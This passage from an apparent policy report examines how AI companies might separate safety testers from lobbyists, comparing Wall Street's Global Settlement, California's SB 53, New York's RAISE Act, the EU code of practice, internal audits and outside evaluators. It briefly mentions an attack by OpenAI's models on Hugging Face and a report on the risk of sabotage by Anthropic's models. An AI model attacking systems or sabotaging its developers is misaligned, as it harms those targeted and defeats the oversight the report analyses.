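This is probably the best example of the speed that advocates of combination describe. Lobbyists and safety staff were working together within days. But the red team and the lobbyists were in different departments, so they didn't need a common boss below the top of the company to do this. A rule that a lawyer must attend every conversation, like the one Wall Street banks had, would have been a nuisance.

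Close cooperation didn't guarantee trust. One administration official complained, "They screwed us", and a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic at first insisted the problem wasn't real. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix the problem. According to a US official, CAISI and the National Security Agency then found Anthropic's first changes inadequate, and the company had to make more. The officials seem to have been persuaded mainly by fixes they could check.

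The trip may also have made the safety staff's later work harder, because they had to help persuade officials to let the company's most powerful products back online. If Graham's team finds a similar weakness in the next model, officials may remember that he argued the company's case in June.

### What separation cost Wall Street

The twelve banks in the Global Settlement lost some of their best analysts. *Institutional Investor* magazine ranks the leading analysts in each industry as "all-stars". The settlement stopped banks from tying analysts' pay to investment banking revenue. *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures, and Their Impact* (2015), a doctoral thesis in finance, reports that many all-stars then left the firms that publish research for investors. Like the study by Dambra and colleagues, the thesis compared changes in an affected group with changes in a comparison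 group.

When all-star analysts left, their banks won a smaller share of the business of selling new stock in the industries those analysts had covered. The losses were largest for IPOs, and they were larger when the departing analysts had been better. Companies that went public with the affected banks also paid more to raise money, especially if they were hard to value.

The thesis concludes that these companies had to accept worse research. That is plausible, since a good analyst is most useful when a company is hard to value. But an analyst who overpraises a new share also makes it cheaper for the company to raise money, at the expense of buyers. Some of the added cost may have arisen because analysts stopped overpraising the shares. The lost market share mattered less to the public, because other banks could do the work.

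The thesis attributes the departures to the rule about pay. An AI company could give safety enforcers and lobbyists different managers without cutting anyone's salary, so it has less reason to fear an exodus. It might still lose a few people who took the job to influence both models and laws.

Small companies have also lost research coverage, but the settlement probably explains at most part of this. Cook cites a 2022 study by SEC staff that confirmed the decline, and attributes it to "a variety of factors". One likely factor is the fall in trading commissions, which used to pay for much of the research. Companies whose shares rarely trade never brought in many commissions. The timing also suggests other causes, because a pay rule from 2003 would more likely cause a single drop than a decline still under way two decades later.

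The settlement could still have contributed. Investment banking used to subsidize research, and when the subsidy shrank, banks would first have cut coverage that lost money. The best test would be to compare coverage of small companies at the twelve banks with coverage at other banks, before and after 2003, but Cook doesn't cite such a comparison.

The law firm Proskauer claims more broadly that removing analysts from share offerings hurt both the companies selling shares and the investors buying them. The thesis gives some support to the claim about companies. The claim about investors doesn't fit well with what happened when Congress let analysts back into the process in 2012. Dambra and colleagues found that the analysts' forecasts became less accurate and that people who bought the shares early did worse.

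### Which benefits need a shared boss?

An AI company could keep many of the benefits by passing information between separate departments.

| Benefit | How separate departments could keep it | What they might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists describe models accurately | Testers send them written findings, including on unreleased models | Early hunches |
| Proposed laws are practical | Enforcers comment on drafts | Quick discussion of the wording |
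| Enforcers prepare for new laws | Lobbyists brief them regularly | Very little |
| Scarce experts help with both jobs | Testers brief officials themselves, or transfer to the policy department for a few months | Time for testing, and perhaps some objectivity when they return |
| Officials trust the company | Officials question the testers and run their own tests | Some personal relationships |
| The safety team has influence | The head of safety can go directly to the board | An executive with a reason of their own to help |

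Written findings can be better than conversation with the testers. A lobbyist who hears about a result at lunch may repeat it to a senator's aide before anyone has checked it. If the testers wrote the result down, the company can later compare it with what the lobbyist said.

Quick answers are harder to preserve when the teams are separated. Suppose a legislative aide asks, the afternoon before a committee vote, whether a clause would accidentally ban a useful test. A lobbyist who shares a manager with the testers might get an answer in ten minutes. If the question has to go through the legal department, the answer could arrive after the vote. The company could avoid most of this delay by having one tester on call for urgent questions and keeping a record of the answers.

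Sending testers written questions wouldn't help with problems the lobbyists don't know about. A tester who sits in on policy meetings might notice that a proposed law relies on a test the newest models can already pass. If she weren't there, nobody would know to ask her about it.

These losses would mostly hurt the company's lobbying, not its enforcement. The earlier break-even calculation depended on how much worse separate enforcers would be at spotting dangerous models, and a slow reply to a senator's aide doesn't affect that. Independence wouldn't make up for missing what officials know about new threats, but officials can brief the enforcers directly.

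It may be impossible to keep informal trust between safety staff and lobbyists without some of the harm of keeping their teams together. People tell colleagues they know well about doubts they can't yet prove, and these doubts are valuable when formal tests no longer settle much. In a memo that the legal department will read, a tester may include only what she can defend. She may share her doubts with a lobbyist she knows well, but that familiarity also makes it easier for the lobbyist to ask her for a favor.

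Influence is the benefit a company could most easily lose by accident. If it moved a junior safety team out of a powerful policy department and changed nothing else, the team might become independent but be ignored. Access to the board would help if the directors listened. Even inside the policy department, the team could not always count on its support, because lobbyists may want a delay one year and a release the next.

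## What forms of separation could an AI company adopt, and does any law require them?

An AI company could protect its safety enforcers from its lobbyists by changing who manages them, what the two departments may tell each other, and who checks the results. A determined executive could get around any one of these measures, so they work better together. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all deal with how companies govern themselves, but none requires a company to separate safety enforcement from lobbying.

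### Who manages the enforcers

Separate reporting lines are the least disruptive measure. They stop lobbyists from managing testers directly, though they slow some coordination and may deprive testers of a powerful ally. But the head of policy could still sit on the committee that decides promotions, or ask the chief executive to pass on a request. The chief executive can also redraw the lines at any time, as OpenAI's frequent reorganizations suggest.

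A chief enforcer is better protected if only the board can appoint or dismiss her. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposed borrowing this kind of protection from US agencies such as the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Its leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can dismiss them only for cause, and the bank pays its costs from interest on government securities. Part of Caputo's argument is that a president who controlled the Federal Reserve might have it stimulate the economy before every election. A policy department could have a similar interest in when a test result comes out.

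Caputo used OpenAI as his example. Under its safety framework at the time, the company's leadership appointed the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board. Membership rotated every year, and nothing in the framework protected members from removal. If the preparedness team found a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. So the board was supposed to check the chief executive, but it relied on information from people he had chosen.

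Caputo suggested that such safety teams report directly to the board, that the board ratify appointments, and that members be protected from removal. He also wanted OpenAI to give the teams dedicated funding that didn't depend on the company's growth. He was worried about profit, not lobbying, but these protections would help against any pressure coming through the chief executive.

They also have drawbacks. The company might struggle to replace a chief enforcer who was bad at the job, and safety staff with more power could slow other decisions. Caputo acknowledged the added friction and noted that US courts had become less willing to accept independent agencies for much the same reason. He thought the friction was justified at AI companies because their commercial goals can diverge from the public good.

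A chief executive could evade the rule by leaving the enforcer in place but moving the enforcer's staff and duties elsewhere, so the board should also have to approve changes to the job. Even then, the board could lose a dispute with the chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days and the company soon had a different board. A company's board can also usually repeal its own rules, whereas Congress would have to change the law to weaken the Federal Reserve.

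OpenAI seems to have since moved away from Caputo's proposal. It put safety under research in July 2026 and, if the *Financial Times* is right, disbanded the preparedness team he wanted to protect. Anthropic has moved slightly toward it by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust a say over outside reviewers, but that doesn't protect employees. Neither company appears to have announced that firing its chief safety enforcer requires board approval.

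As on Wall Street, pay and budgets need their own protection from retaliation. A company can ban bonuses tied to legislation and let the board set the safety budget, perhaps for several years at a time, though a multi-year budget makes waste harder to correct. Testers also need computing power, so a company could leave the budget alone and still delay a finding for weeks by giving them too few chips.

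Shares are a harder problem. If an enforcer owns $2 million of company stock and a bill's defeat raises the share price by 5%, she gains $100,000. The company could pay enforcers entirely in cash, but it might then have trouble hiring them.

### What the departments may tell each other

A company could let its safety enforcers and lobbyists talk freely about most subjects but record any contact about a pending decision, such as whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The record only needs to show who asked whom for what, and when. A lobbyist is less likely to ask for a favor if a director might read the request.

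Recording contact would also discourage some useful candor, and anyone could avoid the record by dropping a hint over lunch. A lobbyist could also go through the chief executive, so the rule should cover requests that the chief executive passes on, though the chief executive may object.

A company could also bar lobbyists from seeing drafts of testers' reports. Testers would send each finished report to the policy department and the company's leaders at the same time, so lobbyists would have current information but no chance to soften it. But they also could not point out wording that outsiders might misread. For example, a tester may not realize that a senator's aide could take "the model provides uplift" to mean that anyone can now build a weapon.

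The easiest way to avoid this rule is to leave the report unfinished, so a deadline would help. The rule could require testers to send the results they have, marked as preliminary, within five days of a first alarming result. They could also decide before testing which results they will repeat, so that they don't repeat only the unwelcome ones.

A company could also give its enforcers the right to correct what its lobbyists say about its models. They would check factual claims in testimony and position papers, but not the company's opinion of a bill. This would catch outdated claims as well as dishonest ones. Checking would take testers' time, especially when several legislatures are in session, and lobbyists could avoid corrections by being vague or by letting a trade group make the claim.

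The right isn't worth much if lobbyists can ignore a correction, so any refusal should go to the board in writing. A stronger version would let the head of safety write to the legislator directly, though few companies would agree to that.

### Auditors inside the company

Someone has to check whether people follow these rules. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2023) suggested ways for AI companies to adopt the banks' three lines of defense. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) focused on the third line, internal auditors, who would tell the board whether the company's risk management works.

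Internal auditors could be particularly useful here because they can examine every department. They could check whether a test report agrees with the testimony a lobbyist gave that week. Schuett warned that audits add friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognize ineffective practices.

Since then, European guidance has adopted much of this structure, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the options in more detail. An in-house team knows the company well and can keep its information confidential, but outsiders may doubt that the team is impartial. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs access to sensitive information and may also want to sell the company consulting services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a chief auditor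 on staff who brings in outside specialists when necessary.

They also distinguish audits of models from audits of governance, which examine who makes decisions and whether public disclosures are accurate. Governance audits are cheaper because they rely mostly on interviews and documents, and their findings stay valid for longer. But they can miss bad practices at a company whose documents look good. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had documented its risks and had policies for handling incidents, yet it didn't fix a known flaw in its software.

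Auditors are also slow. Companies usually audit even their riskiest areas only about once a year, and an unscheduled "rapid" review takes six to eight weeks, according to Gomez and colleagues. If someone held back a finding before a legislative vote, auditors could discover this afterward but probably couldn't prevent it.

### A dangerous result ten days before a vote

Suppose a company's safety framework sets a danger threshold for hacking. A model crosses it if it breaks into a well-defended corporate network without human help in at least half of its attempts. The company opposes a state bill that would require outside tests before any release, and its lobbyists have told legislators that none of its models has reached the threshold. Ten days before the vote, testers find that an unreleased model succeeds in 11 of 20 attempts.

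This is alarming but not conclusive. A model with a true success rate of only 40% would do at least that well about one time in eight, so a careful tester might want to repeat the experiment. Suppose the repeat takes eight days and writing up the results takes three more.

In the combined form, one executive runs both safety and policy. She hears about the result the same afternoon and asks for the test to be repeated before anyone writes up the result, so the report arrives the day after the vote. The chief executive may not know about the first result. The executive knows the old claim is now risky, so she has the lobbyists say that no *released* model has reached the threshold, which is true.

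With *separate managers*, the head of safety and the head of policy both report to the chief executive. The head of safety tells him about the result that evening, and the head of policy cannot hold it back. But the chief executive can, and he knows the vote will be close. He orders the repeat and asks the head of safety to keep quiet until it is done. The lobbyists hear nothing, so they keep telling legislators, sincerely, that none of the company's models has reached the threshold. The testers' work is better protected than under the combined design, but the legislators hear a less accurate claim.

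Under full separation with board access, the head of safety can go straight to the board, the policy department receives preliminary findings within five days, and enforcers can correct lobbyists' claims. The chief executive and the board's safety committee learn of the result on the first day. The lobbyists receive it by the fifth day, along with the number of attempts and the chance of a false alarm. The head of safety objects to the old claim, and the lobbyists must withdraw it or take the dispute to the directors.

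| | Combined | Separate managers | Full separation with board access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the result before the vote | The testers and the executive over both departments | The testers, the head of safety and the chief executive | All of these except the joint executive, plus the board's safety committee and the lobbyists |
| Who can delay the finding | The executive over both departments | The chief executive | The board, which must record its reasons |
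| What legislators hear | No released model has reached the threshold | None of the company's models has reached it | The company withdraws its earlier claim |

Even with full separation, legislators might not hear about the 11 successful attacks, because the company can withdraw a claim without announcing that it was wrong. The directors could have a good reason for silence, such as not wanting to tell thieves that the company has such a model. If the directors want legislators to know, they need a separate rule on when the company volunteers its findings.

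The design can also hurt a company that has done nothing wrong. If the model succeeds in only 7 of the next 20 attempts, the company may have lost the vote over a fluke. If the company supported the bill, the same rules would restrain it from overstating the 11 successes, because its lobbyists would have received them with the warning about chance.

### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) wouldn't require the company in this example to tell anyone about the result before the vote. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone, but not a bad test result. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, normally every three months, but these are confidential. They have to publish a summary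 of a new model's risk assessments only when they release the model.

The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to describe their "internal governance practices" in a published safety framework. It doesn't specify those practices, so a company could put its head of policy in charge of its testers and still comply.

However, the company must follow its own framework. If it promised in the framework that no lobbyist would supervise a tester, breaking that promise could cost it up to $1 million per violation. A company could therefore make its own separation legally binding. It could later drop the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

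SB 53 doesn't mention lobbying, but it prohibits a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models. The ban probably applies to lobbying, and presumably covers testimony, because it isn't limited to published documents.

The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. In the example with separate managers, the lobbyists could honestly say they didn't know about the result. A court might have to decide whether the company could use their ignorance as a defense when its chief executive knew. A company that separates its departments without passing findings between them could be giving itself an excuse.

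The good-faith exception was one of several changes that weakened the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Others cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took whistleblower protection away from contractors. That last change could matter for safety testing if a company hires some testers on contract.

A company may not retaliate against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

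This would help the tester in the example less than it first appears. A result of 11 out of 20 on an unreleased model might not count as a specific and substantial danger, and a policy executive's request to wait might not violate the law. State legislators also aren't on the list of people she can tell. An older California law protects employees who testify at public hearings, but only if they reasonably believe their information reveals a violation of the law.

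Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. Officers don't receive reports that accuse them of wrongdoing. If the head of policy counts as an officer, she would still see reports about everyone else.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act, published by the New York State Senate as *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), resembles California's law on governance and misleading statements and doesn't mention lobbying. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but it defines such incidents as California does, so a bad test result wouldn't count there either. Penalties for repeat violations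 can reach $3 million. The act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees would have to rely on other laws for protection.

New York's law may be easier to extend. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It might be able to make companies disclose who supervises their safety enforcers, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully done. Requiring companies to change who supervises those enforcers would probably take a new law.

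### Europe separates safety from research

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, goes further than either state law. It describes a division of responsibilities that the EU will presume to be adequate:

- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives who run research and products manage the risks that their work creates.
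- At least one other executive monitors this work and carries out risk assessments. That person must not also be responsible for activities that may create the risks, such as research or product development.
- A chief auditor or someone similar tells the board whether the system is adequate.

This is close to what Schuett proposed in 2023. Smaller companies can use a simpler arrangement.

The code's rule for the monitoring executive doesn't mention lobbying. Its examples of activities that create risk are research and product development, and lobbying doesn't obviously belong with them. A company could therefore make its head of policy responsible for risk assessments and still appear to comply. The Basel Committee's guidance for banks has the same gap.

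OpenAI's decision to put safety and research under one vice president seems to fit the code less well than merging safety and lobbying would. But OpenAI could still comply if a different executive monitors risk.

Other parts of the code might limit lobbyists' influence indirectly. Under the code, the board should make sure that the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code's examples of a healthy risk culture include incentives and independence that encourage "an unbiased assessment" of risks, and no retaliation against people who give information to the authorities. A company whose lobbyists pressured its testers would have trouble showing the first of these, but the examples are not strict requirements.

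The code also gives regulators information that doesn't have to come through lobbyists. By the time a company releases a model in Europe, it must normally give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks, redacted only where national security laws require it. A regulator can then compare the report with what the company's lobbyists have said. But the report could arrive too late to help a legislature that voted while the model was in testing.

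The Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, for instance by demanding information or access to a model.

### Can outside evaluators solve the problem?

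Outside evaluators may not avoid the conflict altogether. Although they don't work for a company's chief executive, they may have other ties to the company. In September 2026, Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives thought existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies.

Much of the criticism was about METR, which investigated the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and that it doesn't take money from frontier companies. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. Critics also objected to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work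 out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophes.

METR's reply reasonably answers the concerns about money and timing. It doesn't rule out unconscious sympathy, but Curi reports no evidence that these ties changed a finding. AI companies and safety officials pointed out that the research community is small and that former employees are well suited to testing models. Barring everyone with a friend or spouse at a frontier company might exclude many of the people who can do the work.

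Evaluators also depend on what the company shows them. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about detailed assumptions when it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence. In the hacking test example, an evaluator who arrived after the repeat might never learn about the first 11 successes unless she asked for a list of every test the company had run.

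Even with full access, two honest evaluators could disagree about a close case, and lobbyists could quote whichever they preferred. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research.

Government testers don't depend on AI companies for their salaries, but they can face political pressure. The US testing center, formerly called CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. In October the Trump administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross,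 the national cyber director.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the story, reports that critics worried the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

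Testers at the White House might have more influence, but they would answer to officials who have a position on how strictly to regulate AI. An AI company faces much the same choice when it decides whether to keep its testers in a powerful policy department.

The center has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. The cause may be leadership turnover rather than the White House, since the center has lost two directors this year and has no permanent leader. But the timing doesn't rule out White House involvement, because around April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center.

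If the center's testers answer to the White House, an AI company's lobbyists could seek a favorable finding through officials they already deal with, even if the company completely separated its own departments. This wouldn't always work. In June the testers rejected Anthropic's first attempt to fix its safeguards, even though the company was in direct talks with the administration.
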